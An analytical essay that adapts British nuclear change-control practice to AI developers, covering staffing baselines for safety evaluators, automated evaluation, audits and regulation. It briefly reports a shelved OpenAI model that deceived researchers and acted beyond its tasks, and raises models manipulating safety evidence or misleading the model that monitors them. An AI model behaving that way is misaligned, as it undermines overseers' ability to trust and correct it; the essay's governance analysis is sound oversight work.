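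### How fast the companies change

British nuclear companies review their baseline at least once a year. AI developers can change a great deal in that time. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, released GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and planned another model for October.

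Safety rules also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, or a new one about every 34 days. The company calls the policy a living document, and revising the rules makes sense while people are still learning about the technology. But if the rules change every month, employees may not know which version to follow.

The workforce is changing fastest of all. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Even if nobody left during those 21 months, the share of employees who joined in that period was

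(5,300 − 940) ÷ 5,300 ≈ 82 percent.

If Anthropic grew at a steady rate, its staff doubled about every eight and a half months, so at any time at least half of its employees had been there for less time than that. British nuclear companies treat a high share of staff with less than a year or two in their jobs as a warning sign, and Anthropic would have shown that sign continuously.

New employees are less likely than long-serving staff to know why the company added a particular check two years ago, or whom to ask, although they may be very able and many will have worked on AI elsewhere. The closest precedent is the US airlines of the 1980s, whose growth also left them with a less experienced workforce.

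### Which posts matter for safety

Anthropic's policy names one safety post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. This person approves decisions to develop or release models, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, reviews major contracts, interprets the rules, proposes changes to them and receives reports of violations. A reorganization that left this post empty would be easy to notice.

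Giving one person so many duties also creates a weakness, since the officer proposes the rules, interprets them and makes decisions under them. The policy partly offsets this by letting staff report a suspected breach to an executive who does not work under the officer, and by requiring that a board member receive any report about the officer's own conduct.

For other work, the policy describes tasks without linking them to posts. For example, Anthropic plans to examine its models' behaviour systematically and to keep logs of all its critical development work. A British baseline would also list the skills those tasks need and how many people must have them. Anthropic may keep such a list internally. Without one, a manager would struggle to tell whether moving three people to another team leaves a gap.

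### Growth, spending and the race to release

Anthropic's finances illustrate the commercial pressure on AI developers. Its filing of 2 November 2026 reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Over the same period, the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

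Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because it bought $5.0 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays on longer ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Another $2.0 billion was a non-cash expense for matching employees' charitable donations. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares.

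Despite these losses, Anthropic is not short of money. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The evidence that financially weak airlines had more accidents therefore has little bearing on Anthropic for now.

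The pressure comes more from what the company has promised to spend. Its commitments add up to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate, they equal

$895.4 billion ÷ (4 × $17.0 billion) ≈ 13 years

of revenue. Rijo reports that the company will spend the money over about two decades, so it can pay if sales keep growing, but it needs much of its revenue for computing before it pays anyone's salary. Rivals are also pushing prices down. Price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

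A company in this position gains little by dismissing safety staff. Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, equivalent to about $1.2 million a year for each of its 5,300 employees, much of it in shares. The true figure per employee is higher, because the company had fewer employees during those six months. A hundred employees therefore cost at least $120 million a year.

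Delay can cost more. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter. Suppose a new model would raise its revenue by 10 percent, and the company spends an extra 30 days testing it. The lost revenue is

30 × $184 million × 10% ≈ $550 million,

enough to employ those 100 people for more than four years. The 10 percent is invented, and customers who wait for the new model reduce the loss, while those who switch to a rival increase it. But the comparison suggests that a manager under pressure has more to gain by shortening the tests than by dismissing the testers. At the nuclear plant in the earlier example, cutting 100 posts was worth about 14 days of output, so both temptations were real.

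Managers might also move experienced safety researchers to urgent product work before a release. Because nobody loses a job, a procedure that starts only when the company plans redundancies would not cover this change. A transfer described as temporary may last for several releases.

Safety researchers can lose computing capacity as well. Anthropic spent almost three times as much on computing and infrastructure as on personnel in the first half of the year, and it was still buying more capacity at short notice. If products got priority for that capacity, a fully staffed safety team might be unable to run its tests. In nuclear power, people were usually the scarce resource, so the British guides cover posts much more than the equipment staff need.

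### Whether safety work protects revenue

Reactor owners have a commercial reason to prevent breakdowns, and AI developers have a similar reason to fix faults that their customers notice. A business that lets an AI agent read its files and send its email does not want the agent to lie or exceed its instructions. A reputation for safety can also help developers recruit. According to the website The State of AI, Anthropic's reputation for safety attracted the researcher Jacob Coxon to the company in 2026.

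The attack on Hugging Face shows a limit of this incentive. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data, how its products worked or whether they were available. The harm fell on another company, where the agents reached five customer datasets. A nuclear plant with an equally serious failure would probably have had to shut down, but OpenAI could keep selling its products. Bonta's lawsuit is partly an attempt to make OpenAI bear a cost that the market did not impose.

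A developer can also lose customers by setting limits. Anthropic refused to make its models available for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. Although the dispute was about how customers use the models, not about accidents, it shows that caution can lose a developer business.

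The financial incentive to be careful is weakest for the worst outcomes, in AI as in nuclear power. A company cannot pay for more damage than it is worth, so damage beyond that point gives its shareholders no further reason to be careful. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

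Safety tests can still stop a release. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, so the decision probably had a commercial cost.

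The cost was limited, however, because OpenAI had released three other models that month and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Paying customers would also have noticed and disliked the faults. A danger that customers could not see, at a time when OpenAI had no other new model to sell, would be a harder test of the company's priorities.

One good decision is also weak evidence about the organization that made it. British Energy's managers sometimes put safety projects ahead of profitable work too, while the company was running short of experts.

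### The resignations of September and October 2026

Some employees thought safety was losing priority. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to The State of AI, he told The Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. In a response reported by the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade but judged current models to be low-risk. He was giving a personal view, and he agreed with Coxon about the danger more than he addressed the criticism of the company.

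David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October, and he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, Digital Market Reports reported. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra supports the claim about slowing down.

Two resignations don't show how common such worries are, and people who leave in protest may not be typical of those who stay. Robinson's departure also matters practically, because the person who leads the writing of safety reports knows which tests were hard to interpret and which doubts the reports leave out. A British nuclear company would have listed his post in its baseline and recorded whether anyone was ready to take over. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI had a successor ready.

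British inspectors could question British Energy's remaining staff in confidence, but AI developers face no equivalent inspection. Anthropic, however, promises that its agreements with current and former employees will not prevent them from raising safety concerns publicly, so employees who leave over such concerns can at least say why.

### When an AI model does the work

Nuclear change control assumes that people do the work and that a company can count them, an assumption that is already out of date at Anthropic. Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on Anthropic's October filing, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic estimated in a September post that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under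 1 percent in February. People supervised this work. The estimate is less certain than a count of code because it relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing. Suppose an engineer used to contribute 100 lines of code a day and now contributes 4,500. At ten lines a minute, reading 100 lines takes ten minutes, but reading 4,500 takes

4,500 ÷ 10 = 450 minutes,

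or seven and a half hours. The engineer can spend the whole day reading, check only a sample, or ask another model to do the review. A staffing plan that counted only the time needed to write code would show that the team had people to spare.

Using one model to check another saves time but may add less protection than a second person would. If two people each miss 10 percent of faults independently, together they miss 1 percent. Two copies of a model that misses 10 percent may overlook the same faults, in which case together they still miss 10 percent. Anthropic's policy goes further and recommends that, once AI systems can do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

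The intelligent-customer test applies to Claude as well as to contractors. An engineer who wrote software for years before Claude could probably still do the work without it, at least slowly. Most of Anthropic's employees joined after 2024, and some may never have done their present jobs without Claude. Employees' ability to judge Claude's work could decline while its output keeps rising, so output figures would not reveal the loss.

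Replacing the model also changes who does the work. A company that switches to a new version can alter in a single day how every team's code and research get done. Airwest's pilots faced a similarly sudden switch after their airline's merger.

Automation could make some organizational problems easier to solve. Developers would not lose a model's knowledge to early retirement, and managers could use detailed logs to find out why somebody removed a check, even long after that person had left. Anthropic plans to have AI search its development logs for worrying behaviour by both people and models. If this works, managers would get earlier warning than a yearly review could give them, but they would still need somebody who can recognize when the search has missed something.

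The pace may increase further. Anthropic's policy has a threshold that is met when AI research advances as much in one year as it previously would have in two, plausibly because of automation. The company said in its filing of 2 November that it might "imminently" reach the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had reached it. It based this conclusion more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed. Faster progress would leave less time between releases to find out whether a team had lost a skill it needed.

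### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Advanced AI development shares most of the features that Vicki Bier's team looked for when choosing industries to compare with nuclear power. A few companies dominate it, they depend on specialists, and Anthropic tells investors that the technology could pose catastrophic risks. The main reason for controlling organizational change in nuclear power is that losing expertise can do harm long after the experts leave, and this applies to AI developers too.

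The analogy is weakest on technical knowledge. Engineers can explain what keeps a reactor core cool and work out which tasks depend on people. Anthropic states in its policy that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. A company unsure which tests matter will also be unsure which testers it needs. This makes a baseline less exact, but the company also depends more on the judgment of experienced people, so it has more reason to know who they are.

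Competition creates a problem for AI developers that British nuclear companies did not face with their nuclear rivals, since every nuclear site had the same licence conditions. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did. It has since separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it will not commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus to mean that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

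The argument has some force against a long pause, though it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going. It is much weaker against change control. A developer could record who runs the safety tests, and check before those people move to other work, in a small part of the time between releases and without waiting for its competitors.

Critics of the analogy can also point out that British nuclear sites already had safety cases, regular inspections and 35 other conditions when inspectors added the one on organizational change. An AI developer that adopted change control in 2026 would be starting with one of the last steps. If its managers signed the forms after people had already moved, as British Energy's managers did, there would be no inspector to discover it.

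## Applying nuclear change control to an AI developer

An AI developer could adopt nuclear change control without waiting for a new law. Some steps would work almost unchanged, but others need redesigning because AI companies change faster than nuclear ones, use their own models for part of the safety work, and have no inspector checking how they reorganize.

Take an invented developer with 30 evaluators, who test each new model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before its release. Each works 20 days a month, so together they supply 600 person-days. Testing one model takes 900 person-days, or

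900 ÷ 600 = 1.5 months.

The company releases a model every two months, so the tests fit with half a month to spare. Then a product team falls behind, and the head of research proposes to lend it 12 evaluators. The remaining 18 supply 360 person-days a month, and testing takes

900 ÷ 360 = 2.5 months.

The 18 evaluators can do 720 person-days of work in two months, which is no longer enough to run all the tests, so the company must either delay its releases or drop a fifth of the tests. The head of research expects an AI model to do the rest of the work. Nobody loses a job, and the organization chart may not change.

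### What existing rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. The authorities could start enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission describes the accompanying code as voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and justify any material change to it. Neither the code nor SB 53 sets a minimum number of safety staff or expressly requires developers to assess a reorganization in advance, so a company that does either is acting voluntarily.

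The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to covering the 12 evaluators. A developer that signs it must reassess its safety framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence to the framework "will be materially undermined". Losing the capacity to run a fifth of the tests seems to qualify. But the code's examples concern new ways of developing models, serious incidents and weakened safeguards, so a manager lending out staff might not think of this clause. A small amendment adding reorganizations to the examples would make the clause much harder to overlook.

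The code also requires "adequate staffing" for evaluation teams but gives no number. For time, it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The invented company would meet the time standard even if it dropped a fifth of its work, because its evaluators would still spend two months on each model.

California's SB 53 lists ten matters that a developer's framework must cover (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The list includes internal governance but not staffing or reorganization. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

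SB 53 lets a developer make its own promises legally binding, because the company must comply with the framework it publishes. If a developer promised in its framework to assess transfers of evaluators in advance, it would have a legal duty to do so and would be subject to civil penalties if it didn't. Such a promise would fit under the resource allocation heading in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text based mainly on the European code.

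The company could later withdraw the promise, and outsiders might not notice. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of developers' safety frameworks. For 64 percent of the material changes, the developer's own account did not show what had changed and in which direction. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. These figures are approximate because Claude models did the first round of coding and only Zhu checked it by hand.

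Research on AI safety cases has focused on models and threats more than on staff. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) advises developers to keep revisiting their assumptions as threats, capabilities and benefits shift. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for attention to a system's capabilities throughout its life. Both ideas also apply to evaluators, since a safety case that relies on 900 person-days of testing no longer holds when the company can supply only 720. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what AI researchers have borrowed from nuclear regulation, including risk management, safety culture and liability rules. Control of reorganizations would be a natural addition to that list.

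### A baseline for named safety functions

The baseline needs the most alteration. In British nuclear power, as ONR explains, the safety case defines the qualified people that each safety role needs. An AI developer has no document that detailed, so it has to start from the tests it has promised to run. Each evaluator supplies 40 days in two months, so the invented company needs

900 ÷ 40 = 22.5 evaluators,

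or 23 in practice. If it adds a tenth to the workload for repeat tests, it needs 25. The baseline then reads "25 required, 30 in post", and the head of research can see that five people could probably move at once.

A baseline for the whole company would soon be out of date, because a fast-growing developer may double its staff in less than a year. Controlling changes to a few named safety functions makes more sense. These might be testing models before release, monitoring AI agents inside the company, protecting models from theft, responding to incidents and deciding on releases. The rest of the company could reorganize freely. Those reorganizations could still weaken a safety function, since evaluators, for example, may depend on software engineers in another department to maintain their tools. The entry for each function should therefore list the outside help it relies on.

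A dispute about OpenAI shows why a baseline should record functions rather than teams. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this, saying that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the company's head of safety (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for separate subjects. With a baseline of functions, OpenAI could have shown who combined the findings across those subjects and whether that person had enough time to do so, whatever it called the team.

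When models do part of the safety work, the baseline has to describe them too. An entry for one automated test might look like this:

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Task | Search 50,000 test conversations for attempts to deceive |
| Model | Name and version, instructions, tools, and the systems it can reach |
| Computing | Amount reserved for this test, and who may reduce it |
| Evidence | Share of known faults found, by type, and date of the trial |
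| Human check | Two evaluators who review a sample and can explain odd results |
| Fallback | 120 person-days if people have to take the task back |

If the company replaces the model with a newer version, it has changed the entry and should assess the change, even though no employee has moved. It should also record whether the model is testing itself or a closely related model, which may share its blind spots. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) adds that attacks on the systems that produce safety evidence can lead to harm. For example, a model under test might write text that misleads the model reading it.

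The baseline should also include computing, which the European code lists with people, money and information among the resources that a developer's management must oversee.

### Grading the proposal

The central rule of nuclear grading is that promised precautions do not lower a change's grade. An AI developer can apply this rule unchanged, and it is especially useful here because the head of research is promising that a model will replace 12 people.

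An AI developer would need to define the categories differently, because the British ones depend on whether harm would stay within a site, and people use an AI model in many places at once. The developer could instead grade each change by the dangers it might cause staff to miss before a release. Abolishing a named function would go in the highest category. Cutting a function below its baseline, or replacing people with a model, would go in the second. The proposed transfer would do both of the things in that second category, so it would need a full assessment, whereas lending out two evaluators might need only a quick check and an entry in the register.

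The company also has to grade related changes together. Stan (2026) reported in early July, in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, that OpenAI was merging safety and research under one vice-president. The reported break-up of the Preparedness team came a few weeks later. If OpenAI planned the two changes together, the kind of overarching assessment that ONR describes could have covered their combined effect.

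### Independent assessment

An AI developer could in principle use independent assessment too, but it may struggle to find someone who is both independent and well informed. The head of research wants the 12 evaluators to move, so the assessor should not report to him. The developer could satisfy the European code by having a senior executive who monitors risk and is not also responsible for research or products.

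OpenAI's merger of safety and research makes this separation harder. The merger does not by itself breach the code, because a company can give the monitoring duty to another executive or meet its obligations in another way.

Moving safety staff further from research also has drawbacks. Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from its DeepMind laboratory to its global affairs department, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics feared that the team would lose access to information, as well as some of its independence and its ability to detect threats. An assessor without access to test records, for example, can't judge how many evaluators the tests need.

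In the example, the assessor would first ask which 12 people were leaving. Suppose the company has four evaluators who can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and three of them are on the list. The other 17 people who remain could not cover for them, however many free days they had. The assessor should talk to the evaluators, because they know which tests only one of them can interpret.

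### Testing the automated replacement

The assessor also has to find out whether the model can do the missing work. The 18 evaluators are 180 person-days short for each release, but the model has to take over more than that because people must check its results. If checking takes one day for every four days of work it takes over, the model must replace

180 ÷ (1 − ¼) = 240 person-days,

more than a quarter of all the testing.

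The company can start by running the model on earlier versions of its products, in which the evaluators found serious faults. Suppose there are 40 such faults and the model finds 36. This is a good score overall, but if the other four were all attempts to deceive the user, people should keep doing that kind of test. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. A model that misses 7 percent of faults would still find all 40 with a probability of

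0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 5 percent.

Old faults are also an easy test if the company has published them, because the automated evaluator may have learned about them in training. The company should therefore plant new faults in a copy of a model and see whether the evaluator finds them. It should also count false alarms, because if the evaluator flags thousands of harmless conversations, checking them will take much more than one day in four.

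For the final trial, the evaluators and the model should each test the next product without seeing the other's results. If the model finds faults that the evaluators miss, that would be a good reason to use it alongside them. The comparison cannot reveal faults that both miss, which is a reason to keep some experienced evaluators even after a successful trial.

### Transition arrangements

Transition arrangements need almost no alteration. Five evaluators could move immediately, provided that they have no scarce skills. The other seven would stay for one release while the company ran the trial. With 25 evaluators, full testing takes

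900 ÷ 500 = 1.8 months,

which still fits. The seven would then leave only if the results met a standard that the company had set beforehand. If the model passed for some tests and failed for others, fewer of them could go.

Unlike a nuclear company that has made its experts redundant, the developer can call its 12 evaluators back, because they still work for it. But the product manager has to agree to this in advance, or he will say he cannot spare them. The evaluators also need to keep up with new tests, because their knowledge may be out of date after several releases. A loan should therefore have an end date, after which keeping the evaluators on product work requires a new assessment.

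The company also needs a hold point before each release, where someone confirms that the planned tests are complete. Otherwise a shortage of evaluators could lead to shorter tests without anyone deciding that this was acceptable.

### Indicators and later reviews

The company needs new indicators, but it should choose them as a nuclear site would, based on the risks in the assessment. For the evaluators, these could include the share of planned tests completed before each release, the number of tests that only one person can run, and the number of serious faults that customers found before the evaluators did. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, describes a nuclear site that used an "Operational Capability Index" to measure the breadth of training across a shift. A developer could calculate a similar index for its evaluation team.

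AI developers can also test their evaluators' work directly, which isn't possible for many nuclear specialists. A developer can plant ten faults in a test model and count how many its evaluators find, whereas nobody can stage an earthquake to check seismic engineers' calculations. If the evaluators found nine faults before the transfer and six after it, the company would have a warning before any customer was harmed. With only ten faults, a difference of one or two could be chance, so the company should repeat the exercise.

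The developer should decide in advance what result would lead it to bring people back. The research centre CSET sees a similar benefit in the European code, under which developers define acceptable risk beforehand and so cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release.

Some British nuclear companies wait up to six months to hold the later review, but the invented developer would have released three models by then. It should therefore hold a short review after the first release and a fuller one after the third. The reviewers should look at all recent changes together, because the developer may have moved other people or replaced the automated evaluator by then.

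### Outside scrutiny

Outside scrutiny can't be carried over unchanged because no regulator oversees AI developers the way ONR oversees nuclear operators in Britain. ONR's notice period is also too long, since it expects at least 20 working days' notice of a significant change, which would take up about half of a two-month release cycle. Five days might be enough for a transfer of evaluators if the inspector already knew the baseline.

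Auditors could do part of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that they examine a developer's internal analyses or safety cases as well as its raw test results, and consider whether its culture encourages people to look for hidden weaknesses. They could also review the register of organizational changes and interview evaluators in confidence, as British inspectors did at British Energy. But unlike ONR, which can stop a change, an auditor hired by the company can usually only report a problem.

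The EU's AI Office has more authority than an auditor. Developers that sign the code agree to keep track of key decisions in their risk management and show them to the office on request. It is uncertain whether the office has enough staff to use this information well. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They expected the strictest duties to apply to 5 to 15 developers, so a 100-person unit would have roughly 7 to 20 people for each.

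Independent testers could also fill some of the 180 missing person-days, but the company would still need enough skilled evaluators of its own to judge the testers' work. The code is weak on this point because it lets a developer rely on outside evaluators' own assurances that they have adequate staff.

### Objections to change control

Managers would probably object first to the delay. In an essay, former OpenAI safety employee David Robinson wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). A company with that record may be reluctant to plan every transfer. Robinson himself called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before the release of advanced models (quoted in Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026).

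Change control requires much less than that. If five people each spend two days on the assessment, it takes ten person-days, about 1 percent of the work of testing one model. The product team does get seven of its 12 new colleagues two months late. But if the company moved all 12 at once and still ran every test, each model would need an extra month of testing, and the evaluators would fall half a month further behind with every release. In emergencies, such as a theft in progress, managers could move people immediately and assess the transfer within a week. Also, trial and error works only when people can see the errors, and a company may never learn what a skipped test would have found.

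A more serious difficulty is that a register of changes could reveal release dates to competitors, or show criminals which tests are weak or that a single employee is responsible for an important safeguard. The company therefore has good reason to keep the full register confidential, as nuclear companies often do while planning a change. It could show the register to auditors and officials and publish only whether each safety function meets its baseline. SB 53 similarly lets developers remove sensitive passages from published documents if they describe what they removed and keep the originals for five years.

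Confidentiality can also hide bad decisions, so someone outside the company has to see the originals. Barrett and colleagues found that developers do not give customers the safety cases they would need to build their own arguments. Zhu describes an Anthropic compliance document that lists its own revisions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot verify the listed changes.

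Change control can also turn into box-ticking, even in the nuclear industry, where the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum admits that British companies still complete many assessments after making the change. In AI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75 percent for a strong risk culture because its framework mentioned "embedding risk-aware practices" in daily work, which is easy to write. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating safety culture as a component that an organization can install to reduce risk by a predictable amount.

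A well-designed procedure makes evasion easier to detect, though it cannot make managers take safety seriously. An auditor can compare the date the 12 evaluators changed teams with the date someone approved the move. If half of all transfers happened before approval, the procedure is not working. Limiting the procedure to a few safety functions also helps, because people are more likely to take five assessments a year seriously than five hundred.

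The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows how many safety staff are enough, because researchers disagree on which tests would prove an advanced model safe. A baseline of 25 evaluators could give false confidence if the 900 person-days of tests miss the most important danger.

A company can still answer the narrower question of whether it has enough people to do the work it has promised. Even without knowing the ideal number of evaluators, the hypothetical developer can see that 18 cannot finish the tests in two months. Nuclear companies make a similar compromise, since ONR does not expect a detailed analysis of every task. The developer can then plant faults to check whether the evaluators find the dangers they are looking for.

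The company could, however, eliminate the shortage by committing to fewer tests. If it cut testing from 900 person-days to 700, 18 evaluators would be enough on paper, and the head of research could have his 12 people without breaking any rule. The procedure therefore has to treat any cut to the list of tests as a change to the safety function, and someone who does not want the evaluators for other work has to assess it.
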